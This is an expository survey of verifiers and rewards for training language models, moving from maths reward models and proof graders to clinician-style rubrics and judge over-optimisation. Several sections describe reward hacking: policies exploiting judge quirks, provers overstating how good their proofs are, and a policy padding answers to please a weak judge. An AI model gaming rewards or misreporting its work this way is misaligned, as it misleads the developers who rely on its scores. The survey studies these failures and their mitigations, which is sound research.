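| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
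| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

On all three AP exams, the outcome reward model did worse than using no verifier, while the process reward model still helped. So marks on maths steps were useful in chemistry and physics, which the labellers had never marked. But GPT-4 could already do some chemistry and physics, and exam questions in both subjects have short, quantitative solutions that look like maths, so these results aren't evidence that the marks would help with a history essay.

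The experiments also left two of the four tests of general verification largely open. The researchers deliberately did no reinforcement learning, so no policy could adapt to the reward model's mistakes. They used one fixed generator at each scale, so they did not test whether the reward model could judge a stronger one. A program scored only the final answers, so the 78.2% may include solutions with faulty reasoning.

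### Math-Shepherd: labels from sampled continuations

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, did without labellers by redefining a good step as one from which a model can still reach the right answer. They had a second model finish the solution several times from each step and compared its final answers with the answer key. The "hard" label is 1 if any attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise, while the "soft" label is the share that succeed. If three of eight attempts are right, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.375.

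This gave them labelled steps for about 440,000 solutions without anyone reading one. To check the method, the researchers marked 160 steps by hand. When a 70-billion-parameter model finished each solution four times, the hard labels matched 86% of their marks. Agreement fell with more attempts, because a model can recover from a wrong step. If it recovers in 10% of attempts, a wrong step has a 34% chance of getting a good label with four attempts and a 57% chance with eight. The researchers labelled the full dataset using eight attempts from a 7-billion-parameter model, so the 86% figure may not apply to the labels they trained on.

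The labels were still useful. Choosing among 256 solutions from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a process reward model trained on them got 44.5% of MATH problems right, compared with 40.4% for an outcome reward model and 39.4% for voting. It also beat a reward model trained on PRM800K's human labels. This does not show that sampled labels are better than human ones, because PRM800K contains marks on GPT-4's solutions, whereas the test used Llama's, and Math-Shepherd's dataset was four times larger. The researchers leave the question open.

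They went on to do what Lightman and colleagues had not and trained a policy against the step scores. Mistral-7B, a small open model, improved from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, compared with 31.3% when it trained against an outcome reward model. Afterwards, though, the same reward models were less useful for choosing among its solutions:

| Mistral-7B on MATH, 256 solutions | Majority voting | Outcome reward model | Process reward model |
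|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 35.1% | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| After reinforcement learning with step scores | 42.3% | 41.3% | 41.1% |

Both reward models beat voting before training but lost to it afterwards. Wang and colleagues think the reward model was too weak to judge the improved policy. In a separate test, a small reward model choosing among a large model's solutions also did worse than voting. On easier primary-school problems, the process reward model kept a narrow lead.

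### Why DeepSeek-R1's developers dropped step-level rewards

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried process reward models, which score intermediate reasoning steps, early in the development of R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, but abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists the reasons DeepSeek's researchers gave. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step or judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Process reward models are also prone to reward hacking, in which the model being trained scores well without doing the task well, and the developer has to keep retraining the reward model.

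Lightman and colleagues had avoided the first difficulty by training their generator to put each step on its own line. This works for algebra, but the boundaries between steps are less clear when a model tries an approach, revises it, checks a special case and starts again.

DeepSeek instead used rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks. R1-Zero, a version trained without human-written solutions, scored 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition with numerical answers. DeepSeek-V3, a model built on the same base without this training, scored 39.2%. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) concludes that reasoning ability depends on hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power rather than on large-scale human annotation. But it concedes that such verifiers are hard to build for some tasks, such as writing. For these, the researchers used human annotation to create training examples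 and limited reinforcement learning to hundreds of steps.

Other papers report similar problems with process reward models. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that policies trained directly on these models' scores can exploit systematic quirks in the scores. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that the models typically fail on problems harder than those in MATH and a primary-school collection, and do worse than language models prompted to criticise each step. According to *PRO-Step* (2026), research on process reward models still focuses mainly on formal reasoning, where logic determines whether a step is correct.

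Human step labels now take more work to produce because the solutions are harder to mark. Most annotators for *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of leading models' solutions to difficult problems, had an advanced university education in maths. They had official solutions for reference, and each annotation went through three rounds of review. The whole process took more than 500 hours and produced a test set rather than a training set.

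### DeepSeekMath-V2: training a model to grade proofs

Rule-based rewards that check final answers can miss wrong reasoning behind a right answer, and they can't grade proof problems that have no final answer. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers often write invalid proofs and then judge them valid, even when the flaws are obvious. In November 2025, DeepSeek released a model trained to grade proofs as well as write them.

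The researchers collected 17,503 problems from olympiads and similar contests. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs, revising each several times, and mathematicians graded a random sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a proof with sound logic but minor errors or omitted details got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. The researchers report the number of problems but not the number of graded proofs, so it is hard to compare the labelling effort with PRM800K's.

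They then trained a verifier by reinforcement learning. It reads a problem and a proof, writes an analysis listing any faults, and ends with a grade. If s is the expert's grade and s′ the verifier's, its reward is:

R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|)

R_format is 1 if the analysis has the required layout and 0 otherwise. A verifier that grades a proof 0.5 when the expert graded it 0 receives half the reward.

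Under this reward, a verifier that correctly graded a proof 0 earned full marks even if the faults it listed didn't exist. The mathematicians therefore also graded a set of the verifier's analyses, and the researchers used those grades to train a *meta-verifier*, which checks whether the listed faults are real and whether they justify the grade. Its score became a third factor in the verifier's reward, so an analysis with invented faults earned little even when its grade was right.

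On held-out proofs, the average quality score of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier assigned the quality scores, and the verifier had been trained to score well with it, so some of that rise could be over-optimisation.

### Rewarding a prover for judging itself

The next stage used the verifier's grades as rewards for a *prover*, the model that writes the proofs. The researchers noticed that when a prover wrote and assessed a proof in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even where the verifier easily found a flaw. So they required each proof to come with a self-assessment in the verifier's format and rewarded both:

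R = R_format × (0.76 × R_proof + 0.24 × R_self)

Here R_proof is the verifier's grade for the proof. R_self is high when the prover's own grade is close to the verifier's and the meta-verifier finds the self-assessment sound. The formula gives these maximum rewards:

| Verifier's grade for the proof | Prover's own grade | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
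| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting failure always earns the prover a higher reward than bluffing, and fixing the proof earns the highest reward. The prover can raise its reward by looking for faults in its draft and fixing them before it finishes. But every number in the table depends on the verifier. If the verifier misses a certain kind of gap, the prover gets full marks for leaving it in and saying the proof has no faults.

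### More computing in place of more graders

As the prover improved, its mistakes became subtler and took people longer to find. Shao and colleagues first gave the human graders several machine-written analyses of each proof as a guide. They then noticed that the graders were mostly checking whether a reported fault was real, which the meta-verifier could do too. That let them automate the labelling:

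1. The verifier analyses the same proof many times, independently.
2. The meta-verifier assesses each analysis that reports a fault several times, and a majority decides whether the fault is real.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest grade survive, the proof gets that grade.
4. If no reported fault survives, the proof gets 1.
5. Any other proof goes to a human expert, or the researchers discard it.

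A rough calculation shows why both models are necessary. If one reading has a 20% chance of finding a subtle flaw and a 5% chance of inventing a flaw in a sound proof, sixteen independent readings would find the subtle flaw 97% of the time. They would also report at least one false flaw in 56% of sound proofs, which the meta-verifier has to remove.

The calculation assumes that the readings fail independently. If the verifier doesn't recognise a type of error, every reading will miss it, and the next verifier will be trained on automatic labels that mark proofs containing it as correct. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human graders entirely. The researchers say that spot checks agreed well with experts' judgements, but they publish no figure.

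### How well the proofs held up

Better evidence comes from competitions, where mathematicians graded the model's proofs. For the hardest problems, the model started with 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times, a total of 4,096 analyses before any revision. It then rewrote the best proofs in response to the criticisms, stopping when one proof passed all 64 analyses or after 16 rounds.

| Competition | Result |
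|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 problems, gold-medal level |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 problems and part of a fifth, gold-medal level |
| Putnam 2024, for North American undergraduates | 118 of 120 points; the best human score was 90 |

For the problems that the experts judged fully solved, the model's proofs had passed all 64 checks. On the others, the model usually identified the real faults in its own proofs. This is good evidence against severe over-optimisation, although it covers only 24 problems. On 91 further problems, the model outscored GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every branch of maths tested. The researchers graded these with their own verifier, so the comparison favours a prover trained against that verifier.

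Versions of Google DeepMind's Deep Think and an OpenAI model had reached this level a few months before DeepSeekMath-V2, with gold-level scores at the same IMO. But DeepSeek published its method in detail, so outsiders can see which parts needed people. Mathematicians wrote the grading instructions, graded the first proofs and the first analyses, checked samples of the automatic labels, and marked the competition proofs. The problems came from contests that people had set.

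This verifier did better under training pressure than the fixed reward models of 2022 and 2023 because the researchers kept retraining it on the improved prover's work. Its range is narrower than its name suggests, since it was trained and tested on contest problems, which have short, self-contained proofs that a grader can check without looking anything up. Under the grading instructions, the verifier must reject a proof that relies on a published result without proving it. A referee at a mathematics journal, by contrast, would have to judge whether the author had used dozens of earlier papers correctly.

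### Self-trained verification: learning to find the flaw

DeepSeek needed experts partly because an answer key doesn't show where a solution goes wrong. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, point out that final-answer labels can teach a verifier to reject a wrong solution without teaching it to find the error, such as a missed case or misused lemma. A rejection alone is little help to a model that has to revise its solution.

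Their method, published in May 2026, relies on flaws being easier to find with a correct solution to compare against. They prompt one model in two ways. They give both versions the problem and the attempt, but only the "teacher" version also gets a reference solution. Training moves the "student" version's feedback towards what the teacher would have written, and a separate reward encourages correct verdicts. After training, the verifier works without reference solutions.

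The researchers tested the trained verifier in a loop in which a generator writes a solution, the verifier accepts or criticises it, and the generator revises, for up to 20 rounds. Both models were versions of Qwen3-8B. On problems that the generator solved less than 20% of the time, the loop reached 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with an untrained one. On a harder set, where the generator had failed in all 32 initial attempts, the loop reached 5.5% with the trained verifier. Qwen3-32B, which is four times the size, reached 17.8% and 2.7% on the two sets without a verifier.

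The effect was larger in science. On chemistry, biology, physics and materials science questions that the generator almost never got right, the trained verifier raised accuracy from 1.5% to 21.0%, while an untrained one raised it to only 2.1%. But the researchers repeated the whole training method on science problems, so the result shows that the method works in more than one field, not that a verifier trained on maths can judge chemistry.

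Several comparisons suggest that the quality of the feedback mattered. Training the verifier only on whether its verdicts were right helped slightly. In another experiment, the researchers supplied perfect verdicts and varied only the comments. An untrained verifier's comments raised accuracy by 5.2 points over a message that the solution appeared to be wrong, and the trained verifier's comments added another 3.2. The researchers found little benefit from a version of DeepSeek's meta-verifier, but they had to use GPT-5.2 in place of DeepSeek's expert-trained model, so the result is weak evidence about the original.

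Wu and Raghunathan then used the verifier in training. They took a generator that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning and trained it inside the loop, still rewarding only a correct final answer. Its success rate on the first attempt, before any feedback, rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on the hard problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest. Further ordinary reinforcement learning gave no improvement.

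The generator achieved much of that improvement without the trained verifier. When it criticised its own work during training, its first-attempt accuracy across both sets rose from 23.7% to 29.8%; with the trained verifier, it rose to 31.2%. The difference grew to about four percentage points after 20 rounds of revision.

In this design, the reward comes from the answer key, and the learned verifier only gives advice. If the advice is bad, the generator fails more often but earns nothing for following it. This protects against over-optimisation better than DeepSeek's arrangement, in which the verifier's score is the reward. But it requires a reference solution to train the verifier and a checkable answer to train the generator, and an open research problem has neither.

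### Formal proof as a verifier

Mathematicians have another way to check proofs of problems that nobody has solved before. In a proof assistant such as Lean or Isabelle, the author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program checks every inference. If the proof passes, it is correct as written. The program applies the same rules to a school exercise and a research result, whoever or whatever wrote them, and a policy's confident tone doesn't affect the outcome. Unlike a reward model, the program doesn't become less accurate as the generator improves.

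Language models have become much better at writing such proofs. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, reached silver-medal level at the 2024 IMO with intensive computation, and Seed-Prover solved five of the six problems in 2025. Formal tools can also produce the labels that people once supplied. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) cites recent work that uses these tools to train step-level verifiers, which revives the idea behind PRM800K with much less human labor.

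People still have to check that the formal theorem means what the author says it means. A proof assistant will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement, for example one with an extra assumption that makes the result easy. No program can yet settle on its own whether the formal statement matches the prose.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems. An average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI included Lean versions of many proofs and warned that some results without a Lean version could contain errors.

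The warning proved accurate within a day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs or correct claims. Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, citing the website Retraction Watch, credits an internal audit at OpenAI, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

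Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but this is not an estimate of the error rate, since few people could have read much of the collection in a day. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but also expects errors, possibly serious, among the proofs that no program has checked.

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would help readers judge the unformalised proofs. As with the verifier that accepts 10% of wrong answers, the share of accepted proofs that are right depends on both how often the model succeeds and how well OpenAI filters its output. Readers don't know either of these without the failed attempts.

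Human checking has been slow. Infobae reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. He considered seven relevant, and only one of those had a Lean proof. Other mathematicians complained that some of the texts were badly written, and one expert could not follow a manuscript about one of his favourite problems. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have released the Lean-checked manuscripts first.

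That order would have given mathematicians less to check. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* notes that they would still have to assess the assumptions and significance of formally verified results. The article also gives a rare indication of how long formalisation takes. OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to develop the argument for the Navier–Stokes solution it announced in September, and another 17 to formalise and verify it. If that ratio is typical, a laboratory could soon formalise most of the proofs it publishes, and referees could spend their time on whether the theorems are the right ones.

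## Doctors' checklists: rubrics as rewards

DeepSeek's mathematicians could grade every proof under one set of instructions, because any proof has to be complete and rigorous. Medical answers have no such common standard, since a good reply to a parent whose baby has a fever contains different things from a good reply to a nurse asking about a dose. Doctors have therefore written a separate checklist, or rubric, for each medical question.

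The best-known collection is HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published in 2025. It has 5,000 clinical conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians, or roughly ten per conversation. A language model from the GPT-4 family grades each answer against the criteria. The results include separate scores for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and communication.

A clinician writes each rubric once, and the judge can then apply it to any number of answers, which makes rubrics attractive for training as well as testing. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on about 20,000 medical questions, with 16 attempts at each.

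### Scoring an answer

Gunjal and colleagues, who worked at the data-labelling company Scale AI, turn a rubric with k criteria into a reward with a weighted average:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

Here w is a criterion's weight, and c is 1 if the judge decides the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. A maths problem with an answer key is the special case where the only criterion is that the final answer matches the key.

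One question in the training set is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates the full deficit as 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but recommends giving only about 150 mEq at first because correcting the acidity too fast is risky.

Suppose the policy writes two answers. Answer A works through the calculation correctly, cites the patient's blood results, notes that the acidosis is severe, and recommends all 780 mEq without a warning. Answer B recommends about 150 mEq over four hours and explains that a full correction could do harm, but shows no working. The table shows their scores under the weights from the study's training runs.

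| Criterion (shortened) | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Shows the steps leading to 780 mEq | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Interprets the base deficit as severe acidosis | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
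| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Total | 5.3 | 2.7 (51%) | 2.6 (49%) |

Answer A recommends about five times the safe dose and still wins narrowly. With the rubric's original point values, it wins 12 to 9. A doctor reading both answers would reject A because of the dose. A weighted sum can't reject an answer for one error, because enough points for correct arithmetic can make up for it.

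Gunjal and colleagues also tried an "implicit" method, in which the judge combines the criteria itself. It reads the whole rubric, with each criterion labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and gives the answer one mark from 1 to 10. A judge working this way could mark A down heavily for the dose, but nobody can see afterwards how it weighed the criteria. The implicit method gave the best results overall, and the researchers describe fixed weights as easier to interpret but brittle.

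### What the experts' answers contributed

GPT-4o, not doctors, wrote the bicarbonate rubric and the other medical rubrics. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, wrote rubrics for 20,000 science questions. Each model worked from the question and a reference answer from an expert or a stronger model. GPT-4o produced about 155,000 medical criteria, three times as many as the clinicians wrote for HealthBench.

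They used the rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. For comparison, they trained the same model with a judge that scored each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. In the version published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Gunjal and colleagues report that the best rubric method achieved relative gains over this baseline of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Scale AI's *rubrics as rewards* page, which describes an earlier version of the results, lists a 28% gain on HealthBench as a rise from 24.9% to 31.9%, or about seven percentage points.

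The GPQA result is small but valuable, because multiple-choice questions have right answers and a policy can't raise its score by writing what a judge favors. It also shows that training on rubrics helped with a format absent from the training.

Rubrics written for each question worked better than applying the same generic criteria, such as being concise and containing correct information, to every question. So a rubric is a label that applies to little beyond its own question. The bicarbonate rubric is useless for grading advice to the parent of a feverish baby, and even a small change to the patient's weight would make parts of it wrong. Any generalisation has to come from the model that writes the rubrics, the judge that applies them, or the policy.

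A smaller experiment isolates the human contribution. The researchers trained on roughly 3,500 HealthBench questions, which already had physicians' rubrics, and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's mark, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
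| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

Asking a model to write down criteria before judging raised the score by eight points, with no expert involved. Giving the model a reference answer added another four, and its rubrics then worked as well for training as the physicians' own, even though physicians' rubrics also defined the test. This is a reason for a developer with a limited budget to pay doctors to write good answers and let a model extract the criteria.

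The same table shows that the value of an expert's answer depends greatly on how a developer uses it. Training a model to imitate the answer worked less well than training it on a judge's score alone, but using the answer to write a rubric helped produce the best policy in the comparison. Unlike a demonstration, which shows one good reply, a rubric can give credit to many.

Gunjal and colleagues say even their weakest rubric method clearly beat comparison with a reference answer, but a gap of 0.3 points does not support this. What appears to be the same setup scored 35.9% in one of their comparisons and 37.2% in another, so differences of about a point probably mean little.

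That caution also applies to their tests of rubric design. Using only the essential criteria gave a score of 34.9%, against 37.2% for the full rubric. Removing the pitfalls made no difference, and removing the importance labels raised the score to 38.8%. It is odd that the labels didn't help, since deciding what matters most is a large part of professional judgement. The researchers suggest that models are poor at writing pitfalls because this requires anticipating how an answer is likely to go wrong. Their experiment cannot show whether a doctor's labels and pitfalls would have helped more.

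### How far to trust the judge

A rubric is only as reliable as the model that decides whether an answer meets it. In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Wolfe lists known weaknesses of language-model judges: they tend to favour longer answers and their own outputs, and they struggle to assess answers to questions they could not solve themselves.

To test whether their judges agreed with practitioners, Gunjal and colleagues took practitioner-approved answers to HealthBench questions, made a damaged copy of each, and counted how often a judge scored the approved answer higher. Rubrics improved this rate for judges of every size, especially small ones. Rubrics based on reference answers helped more than rubrics written without them. This test is fairly easy, though, because the researchers deliberately made one answer in each pair worse. Doctors comparing two answers that were both meant to be good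 would often face a closer choice, and late in training, most pairs of answers from a policy are close in quality.

In the training experiments, the judge's size mattered less when it had a rubric, and the smallest judge gained the most from having one. Policies trained with rubrics scored between 25.0% and 27.9%, compared with 22.0% to 25.4% for policies trained on marks given without them.

However, GPT-4o mini supplied both the training rewards and the final HealthBench grades. This is a problem because a policy that learns to exploit GPT-4o mini's mistakes in training will get the same undeserved credit in the test.

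*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can happen on a large scale. The researchers, mostly from Scale AI, trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics, again with GPT-4o mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, they had the model being trained answer questions from a different collection, and both GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers. They treated the judgments of Sonnet, a stronger model that costs 20 times as much per token, as the better estimate of true quality.

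At first the two judges' scores rose together. On the hardest 1,000 HealthBench questions, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached 31.2% with the stronger judge around step 240. Its score with that judge then declined, while its score with GPT-4o mini kept climbing to 72%. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 points to 44. On ResearchQA, a collection of research questions, the policy's score with the stronger judge fell about 22 points from its peak.

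These curves show the same over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues found for reward models, but with a written rubric as the proxy. The stronger judge may also be biased, but a constant bias would only shift its whole curve up or down, not make it fall while the other rises. Nearly all the disagreement came from GPT-4o mini accepting criteria that the stronger judge thought the answer hadn't met. The reverse happened on at most 3.1% of criteria.

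Late in training, the policy's answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. On the science questions, every answer ran to the length limit. Yang and colleagues blame generic criteria that recur across many rubrics, such as "well-organized". A tidy bulleted summary that earns that point on one question also earns it on the others, so training rewards the same formatting thousands of times.

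Their result casts some doubt on the size of the HealthBench gains in *Rubrics as Rewards*, since those came from the same judge. It doesn't affect the gain on GPQA-Diamond.

### Bad judges and bad rubrics

A stronger judge would fix only some of these failures. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the judge's errors from flaws in the rubric. It detects the judge's errors by looking for criteria that the training judge credits but a panel of three leading models rejects. It detects flaws in the rubric by looking for cases in which even strong judges using the rubric favour answers that judges without it consider worse overall.

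The rubric in the bicarbonate example is flawed. Even a perfect judge would give the dangerous answer 51% and the safe one 49%, because each yes-or-no decision in the table is correct. Replacing GPT-4o mini with a panel of doctors would not change the result unless the doctors could also change the rubric or overrule the total.

Researchers have begun to look for such flaws directly. In *RIFT*, Qi, Dickens and colleagues classify eight ways a rubric can be badly constructed, reasoning that training results don't reveal which problem a rubric has. *RubricRobustness* tests the rubric and judge together by taking answers that already have a score, reversing the meaning of statements, removing parts or adding irrelevant text, and then checking whether the score changes. A hospital could run such a test on its own rubrics before training, without collecting new human labels.

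Rubrics are particularly likely to fail near the top of the scale. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues from a theoretical analysis that over-optimisation depends mainly on whether the reward can distinguish excellent answers from great ones. Mistakes in scoring the best answers do more damage than mistakes in scoring mediocre ones, because the policy soon stops producing mediocre answers.

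Yang and colleagues' figures show how quickly a policy can approach a rubric's maximum score. By the last third of training, the 8-billion-parameter policy was earning 98% of the available reward on its medical training questions. GRPO, the training algorithm, then magnifies the remaining differences. If 15 of 16 answers score 1.00 and one scores 0.95, dividing by the tiny standard deviation gives the lower-scoring answer an advantage of −3.87. This pushes the policy strongly away from that answer, possibly because the judge misread one generic criterion.

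As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose writing criteria by comparing answers that are all very good but differ from one another. An untrained policy rarely produces such answers, so they have to come from stronger models or rewriting. A reward model trained directly on these answers may learn to recognise the stronger model's style, but a written criterion about content is less likely to reward that style by accident. The researchers report that these rubrics substantially reduced over-optimisation.

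### Hiding part of the rubric

Yang and colleagues' own remedy keeps the full rubric but leaves out a new random part of it at each training step. They call this *rubric dropout*, after a technique that randomly switches off units in a neural network. Within a step, all 16 answers to a question are scored with the same reduced rubric so that their scores are comparable.

Suppose one answer leads its rivals by 6 points because of a single criterion worth 6, and another leads by 6 points because of six criteria worth 1 each. If every criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 3 points. But the first lead is either 6 or 0, with a standard deviation of 3, while the second has a standard deviation of about 1.2. Dropout therefore makes the reward for a narrow trick erratic but leaves the reward for broad improvement fairly steady. The researchers offer this as an intuition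 rather than a proven explanation.

The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the largest policy, with the full rubric and with about half of the criteria dropped.

| Test questions and training rubric | Best score during training | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medical, half dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
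| Science, half dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline without preventing it, and hardly changed the best score. On the science questions, a developer who stopped the ordinary run near its peak would have had a better policy than one who used dropout and kept going. Dropout is therefore most useful to developers who can't tell when to stop because they have no better judge. Occasionally checking the policy with a better judge is more useful than dropout for developers who have one.

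Dropout helped mostly on criteria about substance. By step 600, the stronger judge accepted 44.0% of context-awareness criteria with dropout, compared with 31.3% with the full rubric, while the share for communication criteria barely changed. Dropping 60% of the criteria made results slightly worse than dropping none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that matters.

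Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both disappear only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results by grouping similarly worded criteria and dropping each group as a whole. The opposite approach, giving more weight to the criteria on which a policy's answers differ most, did worse than ordinary training. It may concentrate the reward on the criteria the policy is already learning to game.

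This evidence is limited because the researchers ran each condition once, the gains at smaller model sizes were uneven, and no person graded the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a better judge than GPT-4o mini, but it could share some of the same weaknesses.

### When judges prefer the machine's version

In September 2026, researchers at Meta described a test of whether leading models recognise expert writing. According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), they removed a section, such as the introduction or conclusion, from published computer-science papers and had a model write a replacement of similar length. They then asked a model to judge which version was better, showing it each pair in both orders. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 each served as both writer and judge.

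The judges preferred the machine-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the pairing. When GPT-5.6 first wrote a rubric for the task, the machine-written section scored higher every time. So rubrics made the judges less accurate here, although they had made judges more accurate about medical answers in Gunjal and colleagues' tests. According to Meta's researchers, sections gained points under the rubrics for breadth and fluency, and experts lost points for things they had left out on purpose.

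The two results are compatible. A medical answer is worse if it omits the safe dose, so a checklist of contents measures part of its quality. Good writing depends partly on leaving things out, which a list of desirable contents can't easily reward. A discharge summary depends on both inclusion and omission, because the family doctor needs the blood test but not most of the thirty pages.

It is an assumption, of course, that the published sections were better. Nobody asked independent experts to compare each pair. But the authors of published papers know their subject, and Meta's method treats their writing as the standard. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) sets out the steps:

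1. Collect passages of expert writing, and split each into a context and a continuation.
2. Have the current policy write its own continuation from the same context.
3. Train a rubric writer to produce rubrics on which the expert's version beats the policy's by as much as possible.
4. Train the policy by reinforcement learning against those rubrics.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the rubric writer can no longer find a gap.

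The method resembles a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to tell real images from generated ones while another learns to generate images that the first classifies as real. The method needs no new labels because the experts wrote the passages for their own purposes. Meta's main dataset had 2,243 training sections from 561 papers.

In a preliminary test with 13 papers, the human-written sections at first scored an average of 4.2 points lower than the machine-written ones. After the researchers revised the instructions for writing rubrics over seven rounds, the human-written sections scored an average of 2.76 points higher on papers held out of the revision process. The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model. After two rounds, it scored 9.60 on papers under the least favourable of three learned rubrics, on a scale where the human-written sections score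 10. Its score on stories rose from 2.8 to 8.2, compared with 6.8 for the best leading model tested.

Novaknown counts 38 human judgements as evidence for the fix. In 18, the researchers compared sections written for their own papers, without knowing which model had written which, and preferred the trained model's version to the untrained model's 16 times. In the other 20, readers compared stories and chose the trained model's version 19 times. If the researchers had no preference, the trained model would win at least 16 of 18 comparisons less than once in a thousand attempts. So the training very probably improved the writing.

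But all 38 judgements compare the trained model with its own starting point, not with an expert. The claim that it came close to human writing therefore depends on rubrics that Meta's researchers had trained, and which they concede may still favour their model. Jason Weston, one of the researchers, announced that they had "solved the AI slop problem", meaning the generic text associated with AI. The evidence is too thin to support this, and the results on Wikipedia articles count against it. The trained model's score on those rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 7.9 without this training. The researchers partly blame the Qwen model that had judged the training outputs.

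The design is also limited because its labels always favour the human version. If a policy wrote better than the experts, the rubric writer would produce criteria that penalise it for the difference. Long before then, the rubric writer could base criteria on irrelevant differences, such as human authors citing older papers or using shorter headings. Preventing this requires people who can judge whether a learned criterion describes good writing or only human writing.

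### Doing without the rubric writer

Meta's researchers had a model write the rubrics but still used experts as a source of examples. To test rubrics made without any expert material, Gunjal and colleagues had six models write them from the HealthBench questions alone, then trained a policy on each set. GPT-4o's rubrics produced the best policy, which scored 34.2%. The other five policies scored between 31.1% and 32.7%, including 31.9% with rubrics from a Qwen model about the same size as the policy. All six scored below the 35.9% achieved with rubrics that o3-mini wrote using reference answers.

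A model can therefore write useful criteria for questions it cannot answer especially well, at least in a field as well documented as medicine. A model trained on thousands of clinical guidelines has already learned a lot of doctors' judgement. In a specialty with little published guidance, its rubrics would probably be worse, and a developer would need a specialist to notice the problem.

Criteria can also come from preference labels. A model can propose a rubric for a pair of answers, and training can reward rubrics that lead a judge to the answer people preferred. This recovers some of the reasons that a bare comparison leaves out, such as whether the doctor chose summary B for the blood test or for its style, but these reasons are guesses because several criteria may explain the same choice. Developers can also add criteria during training by comparing the current policy's answers with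 those of an earlier version, which may help them catch a new trick soon after it appears.

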